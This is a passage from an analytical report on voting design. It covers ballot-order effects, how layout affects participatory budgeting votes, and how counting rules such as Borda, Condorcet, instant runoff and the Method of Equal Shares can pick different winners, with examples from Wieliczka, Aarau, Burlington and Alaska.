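Krosnick, Miller and Tichy's earlier analysis of the same lottery found that George W. Bush's vote share in California in 2000 was 9.5 points higher where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. There were seven candidates, so he was first in only eleven or twelve districts and last in about as many. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans varied with Bush's ballot position in almost the same way. Voters had registered before the election, so the ballot order could not have caused this. The lottery had happened to put Bush first in more Republican districts. Comparing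 the districts where he was first with all the others reduced the gap to about one point, well within the range expected by chance.

The lottery is random, but there is only one draw per election, and the rotation then fixes the order in the other 79 districts. One candidate's result can therefore be badly misleading, and a reliable estimate needs many candidates and elections. The Center for Civic Design (2025), which advises election officials on ballots, still cites the larger figure, a ten-point advantage for Bush, in its guidance on ballot order.

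The finding of no effect for major parties is also disputed. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, a 2014 study of 402 candidates in 76 statewide California elections, reports a small effect regardless of the method of analysis. Name order may therefore have some effect on major-party candidates in general elections, but probably well below the ten points once attributed to Bush.

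### Less familiar candidates

Local elections in California are nonpartisan, and voters often know little about the candidates. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) studied 29,076 of these elections from 1995 to 2021, ranging from mayoral races to races for the boards of small water districts. In contested races, candidates listed first on the ballot received 33% of the vote on average, and the others received 22.9%.

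Most of this gap comes from the number of candidates. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with a tenth in a ten-person race, so candidates listed first are more likely to come from small races, where vote shares tend to be higher. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues estimated that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 points to a candidate's vote share. It also raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The effect was larger for offices such as treasurer and school board member than for mayor, where it was not statistically significant.

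Among non-incumbents, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being listed first, and white candidates gained 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that voters are more likely to overlook non-white candidates, who therefore gain more from a prominent position. The lack of a similar gap among incumbents, whom voters are more likely to know already, fits this explanation, although vote totals do not measure what voters noticed.

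### Project order in participatory budgeting

Projects have no party labels, and the list can be long. On a K-approval ballot, a voter who reads from the top can stop once she has found K projects she likes. If she stops there, projects further down lose her vote however good they are. This is some reason to expect an order effect, but we cannot tell from candidate elections how large it would be. For ballot propositions, however, position seems to make no difference in California or in Texas, which has drawn their order by lottery since 1986. Voters answer yes or no to each proposition separately, so approving an early one does not leave them with fewer approvals for later ones.

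There appears to be no published experiment that shows participatory budgeting voters the same projects in different random orders, or that varies only the display of costs or the wording of descriptions, though a small local trial could easily have gone unreported. Yang and colleagues kept the projects in the same order across all six of their ballot formats to reduce participants' workload. Gelauff and Goel's published data include the order of projects, but if organisers put the projects they expected to be popular near the top, more votes for those projects would not show that position had an effect.

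*Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026) is the nearest work, and examines sites that use Consul Democracy, an open-source platform first developed by the city of Madrid. In Munich's 2025 process, residents could browse 459 proposals and "like" the ones they supported, and the 20 with the most likes went to the final vote. Users could sort the proposals in random order, by date or by number of comments. Since 69% of that year's proposals had no comments, one comment could move a proposal above most of the others when sorted by comments. In the 2026 round, one account wrote about 40% of all comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

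Hausladen simulated 7,134 residents choosing among 459 proposals. When everyone sorted by date or by comments, the typical proposal received nine views, and 7–8% of proposals reached a minimum of about 49 views, compared with 98% in a random order. The number of likes therefore doesn't show whether a proposal failed because residents disliked it or because they never saw it.

However, the simulation cannot show that order affects real votes, because it assumes an effect. It multiplies a proposal's chance of support by 1/(1 + 0.15r), where r is its position, so the multiplier is 0.87 for the first position and 0.40 for the tenth. Hausladen chose this curve to lie between estimates from web searches and candidate ballots. The simulation's results for the other orders also describe an extreme case, because every site in the audit uses random order by default. Sorting by comments affects only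 the residents who select it, and their number is unknown.

### Changing the layout of a survey

Researchers have tested layout more directly in quadratic surveys, in which people spend a fixed number of credits on votes for or against options. Casting k votes on one option takes k² credits, so each additional vote on the same option takes more credits than the last (1 for the first, 3 for the second and 5 for the third).

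In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two layouts for such a survey about social causes. One showed all the options in a fixed list. The other first showed them one at a time and asked people to sort them into "lean positive", "lean neutral" and "lean negative". It then grouped the options that way for the vote, and people could drag them to new positions. Both layouts used the same rules for spending credits. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the layouts with either 6 or 24 options, and analysed data from 40 people, ten in each of the four groups.

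With 24 options, people spent an average of 717 seconds on the sorting version and 450 on the plain list. They changed their votes about 39 times with either version, but moved about nine fewer positions through the list per option in the sorting version. In interviews, nine of the ten people who used the sorting version with 24 options described considering broad social effects, compared with three of the ten who used the plain list. A single researcher classified these answers, which makes this difference somewhat less certain.

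Cheng and colleagues hoped the sorting version would reduce mental effort. On a standard workload questionnaire, it scored lower with 6 options and higher with 24, but neither difference was statistically significant. The extra time it took could reflect deeper thought, as they argue, or just the added task of sorting.

The new layout adds a question for each option, so the experiment does not test consideration alone. The answers do not count towards the result, but answering may affect people's opinions. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether layout would change the winners. Each group had only ten people, and each person saw a random selection from 31 causes, so the groups were not voting on the same list.

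Wellings et al. (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, borrowed the budget bar from knapsack voting for cumulative voting, in which people distribute a fixed number of points. The bar showed how many points remained. They compared how satisfied voters were with different versions of the screen, but finding out whether the bar affects the result would also require comparing the votes.

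### What Gelauff and Goel leave open

Gelauff and Goel treat consideration as part of elicitation. This simplification is reasonable for their purposes, because each ballot format on the Stanford platform has its own screen and organisers choose the two together. Even their comparison of knapsack ballots with knapsack ballots inferred from rankings measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two screens.

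As a result, an organiser who wants cheaper projects to win cannot tell from their results whether showing a running total or printing the costs in larger type would be enough. She also cannot tell which features would still work with a different ballot. Fairstein, Benade and Gal's experiment with about 1,800 people has a similar problem, because it showed costs with only some ballot formats.

A city could answer part of this question during an official vote by giving everyone the same K-approval ballot, but randomly showing half the voters the costs beside the titles and the other half the costs only after a click. All the votes would still be counted together, and researchers could compare the two halves afterwards. Some residents might object to different ballots, although California has varied its ballots between districts since the 1970s.

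### How much to show

One reason to show voters more is that many of them know little about what they are voting on. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, cite evidence that information takes effort to process and that giving it to people can change how they vote. Someone who approves the pool without knowing that it would take 80% of the budget might well regret it. Goel and colleagues argue that showing voters the budget limit encourages them to weigh costs against benefits. More information may also reduce the effect of ballot order, which in the California results seems to matter least when voters have other information to go on.

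The obvious disadvantage of longer project descriptions is that they take more effort to read. In Gelauff and Goel's analysis of 121 ballots, voters took longer when descriptions were longer, but they were no more likely to leave without voting. Voting time rose by only about five seconds for every thousand extra characters, which most adults would need around 40 seconds to read. Cities with long descriptions may differ from others in many ways, but this suggests that the typical voter skips most of the additional text and may miss an important drawback mentioned in the last paragraph.

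Camara and colleagues propose giving people a reason to learn. In one version, committee members first predict the margin of the vote, knowing they will be paid generously for accuracy, and then choose between two options by majority rule. They show that this can work in theory under strong assumptions, but paying everyone in a city for their predictions would be much harder.

A more serious objection to showing more is that organisers can use the display to steer the vote. A city that wants trees instead of a pool could put an attractive photograph beside the trees and the cost in large type beside the pool. Every statement on the ballot could still be true, and a recount would not reveal the influence because the ballots would accurately record what people marked. Showing less doesn't remove this power, since organisers would still decide what to leave out and which project comes first.

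An online vote could reduce the effect of order fairly well by listing the projects in a new random order for each voter. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) describes survey experiments that did this with candidates, including one on the 2022 mayoral election in Oakland. With 20 projects, each would come first for about one voter in 20, so a two-point advantage for first place would add only about 0.1 points to each project's overall share. Some projects may still benefit more than others, as non-white candidates did in California's local elections, but the organisers would no longer choose which project comes first.

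Cost display has no equally neutral setting. If hiding the costs favours expensive projects and showing them favours cheap ones, showing them to a random half of the voters would produce a result somewhere in between, which there is no particular reason to consider fair. The organisers have to choose, but they can use the same layout for every project and publish it before voting begins, so that supporters of the pool can object.

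## Aggregation: how the same ballots give different winners

A new counting rule, unlike a new ballot format or page layout, can change the result even if every ballot stays the same. For example, the scores 1, 2 and 9 have a mean of 4 but a median of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method as a function from ballots to a group decision, which covers only what this report calls the aggregation rule.

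The thirteen voters in the opening example lost their pool when the organisers sorted projects by votes per unit of cost instead of by votes. Different counting rules can also produce different winners when cost plays no part, such as when people rank candidates for a single post.

### Eleven voters and three winners

Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
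|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 5 | B, D, A, C |

Two of the best-known ways to count such ballots come from eighteenth-century France. The Marquis de Condorcet compared the candidates two at a time. A candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head is the Condorcet winner. Jean-Charles de Borda gave points for each position. With four candidates, a first place is worth 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last place none.

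Both counts use the next table. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the candidate on the left above the candidate at the top. A candidate earns one Borda point for each rival ranked lower on a ballot, so each row adds up to the Borda score of the candidate on the left.

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| B | 5 | – | 5 | 10 | 20 |
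| C | 4 | 6 | – | 6 | 16 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 5 | – | 11 |

A beats B 6–5, C 7–4 and D 6–5, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B wins the Borda count with 20 points to A's 19. B loses narrowly to A and C but beats D 10–1, and the size of that win adds to its Borda score.

Instant runoff, the usual way of counting ranked ballots in American elections, starts by counting only first places. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate on it. B has 5 first places, C has 4, A has 2 and D has none. D drops out first, which changes nothing, and A drops out next. Both of A's supporters rank C second, so C beats B by 6–5 and wins. All four of C's supporters ranked A second, but instant runoff never counts those second choices because C is never eliminated.

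The same ballots have now produced three winners, each with an awkward feature. A is the first choice of only two voters. C ranks below A on seven of the eleven ballots. B's Borda lead over A depends on where voters rank D, who is nobody's first choice. If B's five supporters moved D from second place to last, A would win the Borda count by 24 points to B's 20, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

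Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there are limits to how far a rule can avoid such problems. His theorem applies when there are at least three candidates and voters may rank them in any order. If a rule always respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two candidates using only how voters order those two, then a single voter dictates the result. Designers therefore have to decide which faults to accept. The argument between supporters of Borda and Condorcet is still not settled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

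### Unranked candidates

A Borda count needs a rule for incomplete ballots, because many people leave part of a ranked ballot blank. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) found that 41.8% of voters in 430 single-seat elections ranked only one candidate. The organisers have to decide how many points such a ballot gives to that candidate and to the others.

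*An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) describes three ways to score ballots that leave some candidates unranked. Its scale ends at 1 instead of 0, so with four candidates a full ranking gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The "untreated" count gives ranked candidates their usual points and unranked candidates nothing. The "modified" count also gives unranked candidates nothing, but if a voter ranks only one candidate, that candidate gets just 1 point. The "averaged" count gives ranked candidates their usual points and divides the remaining points equally among the rest.

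Suppose that B's five supporters in the example had ranked only B, and the other six had submitted the same full rankings as before.

| Borda count | Points from each ballot with only B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4 for B | 20 | 31 | 22 | 7 |
| Modified | 1 for B | 20 | 16 | 22 | 7 |
| Averaged | 4 for B, 2 for each of the others | 30 | 31 | 32 | 17 |

B wins easily under the untreated count, comes third under the modified count and loses to C by one point under the averaged count. Fox and Bruyns prefer the averaged count because every ballot then contributes the same total number of points.

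Such details can decide real elections. In November 2022, Oakland, California, used instant runoff for a school board seat, and the county's first count made Nick Resnick the winner. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that the registrar then found and corrected an error in the counting algorithm, and announced that Mike Hutchinson had won by 256 votes. The change came from correcting a mistake rather than choosing a different rule, but the same ballots still produced a different winner.

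### Leftover money

In participatory budgeting, the organisers also need a rule for leftover money. In the earlier example, $30 of the $100 budget is left and the next project in line costs $50. The organisers could part-fund that project, skip it or save the money. Part-funding makes sense for planting trees, where $30 buys three-fifths of the trees, but not for a footbridge.

The Polish city of Poznań used another rule for its 2024 green projects budget, according to Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting data. Under this rule, the city funds projects from most votes to fewest until one costs more than the money left. If the remaining money covers at least 80% of that project's cost, the city funds it and pays the difference from a reserve. Otherwise it stops. In the $100 example, the city would stop with $30 left, because that is only 60% of the next project's $50 cost.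 If that project cost $37, the city would fund it.

The exact percentage can change which projects are funded. When the organisers sort the thirteen voters' projects by votes per unit of cost, they fund the bike path first and have 60 left, which is 75% of the pool's cost. They would build only the bike path under an 80% threshold, but under a 75% threshold they would also build the pool, taking the other 20 from the reserve.

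### The Method of Equal Shares

Greedy aggregation can let one group of voters decide how to spend almost the whole budget, however it handles leftover money. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on a website for cities interested in the method, gives an example with eleven voters and €1,100. Seven voters approve a €700 bike path, and six of those seven also approve a €400 outdoor gym. These two projects have the most votes, so greedy aggregation funds both and spends the whole budget. The other four voters get nothing, because no money is left for the €200 playground they all wanted.

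Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose giving each voter control over an equal part of the budget. The money is virtual, and residents do not pay anything themselves. With approval ballots, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. Each voter's share can go only to projects that the voter approved.
2. Set aside every project whose supporters do not have enough money left between them to pay for it.
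3. For each of the other projects, split the cost as equally as possible among its supporters. Anyone who cannot afford an equal part pays whatever they have left, and the rest make up the difference.
4. Fund the project with the lowest payment per supporter, not counting those who ran out of money, and deduct everyone's payments.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no project is affordable.

As an example of step 3, suppose a €50 project has five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each and the other three pay €13.33. In symbols, if rᵢ is the amount that voter i has left and cⱼ is the cost of project j, the payment for project j is the smallest ρⱼ for which

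Σ min(rᵢ, ρⱼ) = cⱼ,

where the sum covers the project's supporters.

The thirteen 2-approval ballots from the opening example are a good test because greedy aggregation selected only the pool (P). The budget is 100, so each voter starts with 100/13, or about 7.69.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Money they hold | Payment per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool (P) | 80 | 13 | 100 | 6.15 |
| Bike path (B) | 40 | 9 | 69.23 | 4.44 |
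| Trees (T) | 30 | 3 | 23.08 | not affordable |
| Street lights (S) | 30 | 1 | 7.69 | not affordable |

B has the lowest payment, so the method funds it and takes 4.44 from each of its nine supporters. They keep about 3.25 each, and the other four voters still have 7.69 each. Together, all thirteen hold 60, which is not enough for P. The supporters of T and S still cannot afford their projects, so the method stops with 60 unspent.

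Because this often happens, cities add a completion step. A greedy one goes through the remaining projects from most votes to fewest, skips P because it does not fit, and adds T and S. The city builds the bike path, the trees and the street lights, as it would with votes-per-cost aggregation. Equal shares accounts for only part of this result, since the completion step spends 60% of the money and selects S, which has a single vote.

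A second way to complete the result is to give everyone a larger virtual share and run the method again, as long as the winners still fit into the real budget. That would not help here, because once each share reaches 9.23, the voters can afford P as well as B, and the two together cost 120, which is more than the real budget.

### Two versions of equal shares

The website's instructions differ from the five steps above only in choosing the project with the highest "effective vote count" instead of the one with the lowest payment per supporter. A supporter who pays a full share counts as one vote, and a supporter who can afford only half of that counts as half a vote. Since the payments add up to the cost, the effective vote count equals cⱼ/ρⱼ.

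In the first round this is 80/6.15 = 13 for the pool and 40/4.44 = 9 for the bike path, so this version funds the pool. Each voter then has 1.54 left, and no other project fits into the remaining 20. The two versions of the Method of Equal Shares therefore choose different winners from the same thirteen ballots.

The versions differ in what they assume about how much voters benefit. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) states the method in a general form, which always buys the project with the lowest price per unit of benefit. If each approved project is worth the same to a voter, this is the project with the lowest payment. If an approved project is worth its cost, it is the one with the lowest payment divided by cost, which is the highest effective vote count. The same two assumptions distinguish votes-per-cost aggregation from ordinary greedy aggregation.

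Both versions start by giving everyone the same spending power, which supports a formal guarantee called extended justified representation. Roughly, if a large enough group of voters agrees on enough projects, the result must include a fair amount of what that group approved. Greedy aggregation has no such guarantee, and it left the playground's four supporters without a fair share.

### Wieliczka and Aarau

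Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, used the method in April 2023 to spend one million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. Voters could approve as many of the 64 projects as they liked, and 6,586 people took part. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those from counting the same ballots by total votes.

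| | Equal shares | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with none of their approved projects funded | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among voters who approved at least two projects | 9% | 15% |
| Average number of approved projects funded per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Greatest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

Equal shares dropped four projects that greedy aggregation would have funded and used the money for eleven others. Some of the eleven were in the south of the municipality, which would otherwise have received nothing.

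Each voter's share started at about 151 złoty, and the completion step raised it to 313. Some popular projects still lost because their supporters had already spent too much on others. For example, an outdoor "green lesson" project in the village of Mietniów cost 50,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 49,998 left between them.

These figures favour equal shares, and the team that produced them included all three of the method's inventors. Most of the measures in the table count projects and ignore their size, which helps any rule that replaces a few expensive projects with many cheap ones. The comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way if they had expected a greedy count. A resident who cared only about one of the four dropped projects was worse off. Still, anyone who wants as many voters as possible to get something they asked for has good reason to prefer this result.

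Aarau, in Switzerland, used the method two months later for a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the method funded 17 projects, with at least one in every district, while a count by total points would have funded only projects in the central district or for the whole city. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) also reports more winning projects from the same budget and broader representation of voters' preferences. Most of the winners cost little relative to the points they received, so funding more projects does not mean that residents got more for their money.

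### Thirty-one budgets counted again

Wieliczka and Aarau may not be typical because both cities had decided to try something new, and invented examples are usually chosen because the rules disagree on them. Gelauff and Goel provide a broader test, using ranking ballots from 31 elections on the Stanford platform. They counted each set of rankings in twelve ways. Five were versions of the Borda count, and five treated each voter's top one, two, three, four or five projects as approvals. The other two went down each ranking and filled a knapsack, either skipping a project that did not fit or including part of it.

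For each count, they listed the share of the budget that went to each project. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two counts divide the money in the same proportions and 0 if they fund no project in common. If two counts each fund four equally expensive projects and have three in common, the similarity is 0.75.

| Counts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Any two versions of the Borda count | 0.90 to 1.00 |
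| 1-approval and 2-approval | 0.91 |
| 1-approval and 5-approval | 0.76 |
| 1-approval and knapsack with part-funding | 0.83 |
| 1-approval and knapsack with skipping | 0.71 |
| The two knapsack counts | 0.81 |

Different versions of the Borda count usually led to much the same spending. The version that differed most, like the modified count that put B third, gives voters fewer points to award if they rank fewer projects. Switching between 1-approval and 5-approval changed the spending more, by roughly as much as replacing one of four equally expensive projects.

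The two knapsack counts differ only in how they treat a project that does not fit the budget, yet their similarity is just 0.81. In these elections, that difference mattered more than the choice between versions of the Borda count, which mathematicians have discussed much more. Knapsack with skipping also produced the cheapest winners. Winning projects under the other eleven counts cost 2% to 22% more, depending on the count and on whether one compares all the winners or only the most expensive.

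Gelauff and Goel call the comparison crude. An average similarity of 0.75 could mean that every city would have replaced one project in four, or that a quarter of the cities would have replaced everything and the rest nothing. An expensive project also affects the similarity far more than a cheap one. Some rankings may have been too short to fill a knapsack or supply five approvals, and if so, the table probably understates some of the differences.

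### Agreement in ranked elections

Flanigan and Volić report, however, that instant runoff and Condorcet methods choose the same winner in more than 99% of about 3,000 real elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. Calia and colleagues compared more rules on 521 single-winner elections, about an eighth of them from trade unions and similar organisations.

| Rules compared | Same winner |
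|---|---|
| Instant runoff and Condorcet | 98.4% |
| Borda and Condorcet | 94.8% |
| Borda and instant runoff | 93.7% |
| Most first places and instant runoff | 91.4% |
| Most first places and Borda | 89.4% |

The 99% figure therefore compares two unusually similar rules. Even so, all the rules Calia and colleagues tested, including a fifth rule that eliminates candidates by Borda score, agreed on the winner in 85.4% of the elections.

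Different rules often pick the same winner, partly because many elections are not close. Joe Biden won Hawaii's 2020 Democratic primary after his last rival had withdrawn, and any sensible rule would have made him the winner. Disagreements become more common as the leading candidates get closer. In the American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election, James Bray had the most first-place votes and won both the instant runoff and every head-to-head contest, but he would have lost a Borda count by 39,424 points to 39,518.

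Short ballots also raise the agreement rate. About four in ten voters rank only one candidate, and if everybody did, all of these rules would choose the candidate with the most votes. Calia and colleagues expect more disagreement where voters rank more candidates, but they have not proved it.

The 99% and 0.71 figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of elections with the same winner, the second measures how much spending overlaps, and they compare different pairs of rules. They therefore don't show that the counting rule matters only for budgets. A somewhat fairer comparison uses the 27 multi-seat elections in Calia and colleagues' data, where counting first places and counting Borda points would have given about 90% of the 98 seats to the same candidates. For the same two rules, Gelauff and Goel's similarity is about 0.8.

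Rules are likely to agree less in a budget vote. In a single-winner election, the choice of rule matters only when the contest for first place is close. A budget vote with 20 projects nearly always has some that only just win or only just lose, and replacing one of them may free enough money to change which others are funded. But 27 elections and 31 budget votes are too few, and too different from each other, to show how much of the gap comes from this.

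### Burlington and Alaska

Condorcet counting can also produce no winner. In the Oakland school board election, more voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick than the reverse, and likewise Resnick to Pecolia Manigo and Manigo to Hutchinson. Organisers who want a Condorcet method therefore need a further rule for such cycles. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in all but 2 of 538 American elections, all but 14 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all of 328 Australian ones. In the 16 exceptions, three established rules for breaking cycles agreed, apart from ties, but Todd and Volić's new rule chose the same winner in only six.

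A Condorcet winner is known to have lost the instant runoff in only two American elections. The first was the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Kurt Wright had the most first places, with 2,953, but Bob Kiss won the instant runoff. Andy Montroll, the Condorcet winner, came third in first places but beat Kiss head to head by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. He would also have won a Borda count. Like the eleven invented ballots, the city's ballots give three different winners, depending on how they are counted. Burlington repealed instant runoff in 2010.

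The second was Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, reconstructed the count from the ballots. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,799 first-place votes. Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, both Republicans, had 58,973 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola, and 11,290 ranked nobody else. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026 and won the seat.

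But Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451, and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. He would also have won a Borda count, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, by 189,076 to Peltola's 170,717. Much like candidate A, he had many second places that instant runoff never counted.

Graham-Squire and McCune do not think this one result discredits instant runoff. The race was close, the Republicans had split their vote, and Palin was unusually polarising. They point out that if Begich had won as the Condorcet winner, Peltola's supporters would have objected that she had the most first-choice votes. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* concludes from about 4,000 elections that choosing between instant runoff and a Condorcet method makes little practical difference. That fairly describes the typical election,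 but in Alaska the choice decided a seat in Congress.

The three candidates ran again in the general election that November. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) reports that the share of Peltola's voters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62% to 42%. Peltola again won the instant runoff, and this time she was also the Condorcet winner.

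## Where one component ends and the next begins

Recounting Alaska's ballots under another rule changes only the aggregation, because everyone has already voted. Other features of a vote are harder to assign to one component. A live budget bar is clearly part of what voters see, but it may also change what they think they are being asked. Researchers have divided voting methods in several ways, and most of these divisions have no separate part for what voters see.

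### Earlier divisions

Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, define a voting procedure by the ballots it accepts and the way it counts them. They assume that voters have clear preferences and fill in their ballots to get the result they like best. Under that assumption the ballot's layout can't matter, so the definition omits it. They also explicitly set aside several other topics, including who may vote, who gets nominated, how the agenda forms and how people use polls.

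Fishburn (1983) had earlier taken a much wider view in *Dimensions of election procedures*, which lists nominations, agenda formation, candidate strategy, voter psychology, ballot forms, methods of aggregation and costs, among other things. Information display could go under ballot forms or voter psychology. But this is a list of what to examine when comparing elections, and it includes things an organiser cannot choose, such as voter psychology.

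Tideman (2006), in *Collective decisions and voting*, divides a voting procedure into five elements, including setting the agenda, eliciting evaluations and processing them. Setting the agenda means deciding which options people will vote on, a step Brams and Fishburn leave out. Eliciting evaluations concerns what voters tell the organisers. Display is information the organisers give voters, so it fits only loosely under elicitation, though no better place is obvious.

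*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) borrows terms from software to describe participatory budgeting. The front end is the interface and the elicitation format, and the back end is the aggregation rule. This puts display and the question together in the front end, which suits someone building a voting website, since the same team will probably design both, but is less helpful for explaining a result. In their polls, Amster and colleagues asked people to choose between two budgets and randomised which one came first, in case people favoured whichever they saw first. The question was the same in either order, so they were guarding against an effect of display alone.

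### A test for sorting features

To place a feature, imagine changing it and leaving everything else alone.

1. If the change affects which ballots are valid or what the question means, the feature belongs to elicitation.
2. If it affects only what voters see, the feature belongs to consideration.
3. If it can change the result while the ballots stay the same, the feature belongs to aggregation.

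The phrase "what the question means" needs a standard, because almost any change to a screen might lead somebody to read the question differently. The standard used here is a hypothetical patient voter who knows all the facts about the projects, has settled opinions and answers honestly. A change to the screen changes the question if it would require her to give a different answer, and otherwise changes only the display.

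The standard is useful for classifying a request to rank by value for money. Ranking by value for money and ranking by preference allow exactly the same ballots, but Ana, one of the three voters in the earlier table, honestly puts project A first by value and last by value for money. The request is therefore part of elicitation, even though it is only a few words on a screen. Organisers who simplify it to "preference" are asking a different question. A reminder to think about costs, however, belongs to consideration, because the patient voter has already thought about them.

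The budget bar on a knapsack ballot also belongs to consideration, because a voter could add up the costs herself and the spending limit applies with or without the bar. On a K-approval ballot the answer is less clear. "Which projects do you approve of?" leaves unclear whether she should approve a pool that the city could not afford along with her other choices. If a bar turns red when her selection exceeds the budget, she may reasonably conclude that she should stay within it. The test then has two answers, because the question is vague enough that the display can change how she interprets it. A sentence such as "Your choices may cost more than the budget" would remove most of the ambiguity.

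The word "consideration" can be misleading. The Stanford platform's ranking screen is nearly the same as its approval screen, but adds a step in which voters rank the projects they selected. Gelauff and Goel call this an additional consideration step, since it may lead people to weigh costs differently. Under the test it is elicitation, because it collects a ranking, which an approval ballot does not accept.

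### One cap with two uses

The cap K limits how many projects a valid ballot may contain, so it belongs to elicitation. But the Stanford platform also uses K when it counts rankings. With M projects, its Borda count gives M − k points to the project in place k, and ½(M − K − 1) points to each project the voter did not rank. The latter value is the average of the points that would remain if the voter had ranked K projects.

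Suppose five people vote on ten projects. Two rank only the pool. The other three leave the pool out and rank the trees, one placing them second and two placing them fourth.

| Cap | Points for an unranked project | Pool | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4 | 2.5 | 9 + 9 + 3 × 2.5 = 25.5 | 8 + 6 + 6 + 2 × 2.5 = 25 |
| K = 6 | 1.5 | 9 + 9 + 3 × 1.5 = 22.5 | 8 + 6 + 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 23 |

All five ballots are valid under both caps, but the pool is ahead with K = 4 and the trees are ahead with K = 6. The cap is therefore part of aggregation as well as elicitation. Here the organisers can separate the two uses with another version of the count that Gelauff and Goel describe, which replaces K with the number of projects each voter ranked. Changing the cap then doesn't affect how ballots already submitted are counted.

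### Project order and ties

The order of projects on a ballot normally belongs to consideration, since a patient voter would read the whole list. It can also affect the count. *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting* (Rey, Endriss and de Haan, 2020) presents a model in which ties go to the project with the lowest number. If a city did this and numbered the projects from the top of the ballot, moving a project up the list would help it win ties.

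In the election with thirteen voters, the pool and the bike path tied at nine votes each when four people responded to the larger type. The city builds only the pool if the pool has the lower number, but it builds the bike path, the trees and the street lights if the bike path does. Gelauff and Goel say that ties can be resolved arbitrarily and matter only for the last project funded when the money runs out. In this example the pool could be both the first and the last project funded, so the tie decides the whole budget. Drawing lots would prevent the project order from affecting the count.

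Breaking a tie by lot or by a fixed rule is aggregation, because it changes the result without changing any ballot. If the organisers instead hold a second vote between the tied projects, they need a new question, display and count. Brams and Fishburn avoid the issue by letting their rules return more winners than there are places.

In a legislature, the order in which options are voted on can decide which one wins. Brams and Fishburn describe three voters who choose among a, b and c by majority, two options at a time, and rank them abc, cab and bca from best to worst. If a meets b first, a wins and then loses to c. The option that enters last always wins if everyone votes honestly, and always loses if the voters know one another's rankings and vote tactically. The order determines which pairs people vote on, so it is part of elicitation. But if the voters had submitted full rankings instead,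 a clerk could have used them to run the same two contests, and the order would have been part of aggregation. Grofman, in *Some Notes on Voting Schemes and the Will of the Majority*, treats changing the order of votes as a way for committee members to manipulate a decision, separate from misstating their preferences or adding and removing options.

### A knapsack vote computed from a ranking

Whether a step belongs to elicitation or aggregation can depend on whether it happens before or after people submit their ballots. When organisers convert a submitted ranking into a knapsack vote, the voter has already finished, and converting the same rankings differently, such as by funding part of a project instead of skipping it, can change the winners. The conversion is therefore part of aggregation, which is where Gelauff and Goel list it. On a knapsack screen, the voter fits the projects into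 the budget herself before submitting, so the budget limit is part of elicitation. Boston's 2016 vote used both procedures, so fitting projects into the budget was aggregation for people voting on paper and elicitation for those voting on a screen. If software converted a voter's ranking immediately and asked her to confirm the resulting knapsack, that would also be elicitation.

Gelauff and Goel also use computed ballots to estimate how people would have voted on a knapsack screen. The arithmetic is the same, but the estimate requires an assumption about voters' behaviour, which could be wrong if, for example, a voter wanted two projects only as a pair. A city that announces a rule for converting rankings can count the votes without such an assumption, although it may need one to claim that knapsack voting would have produced the same result.

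### Results shown while voting is open

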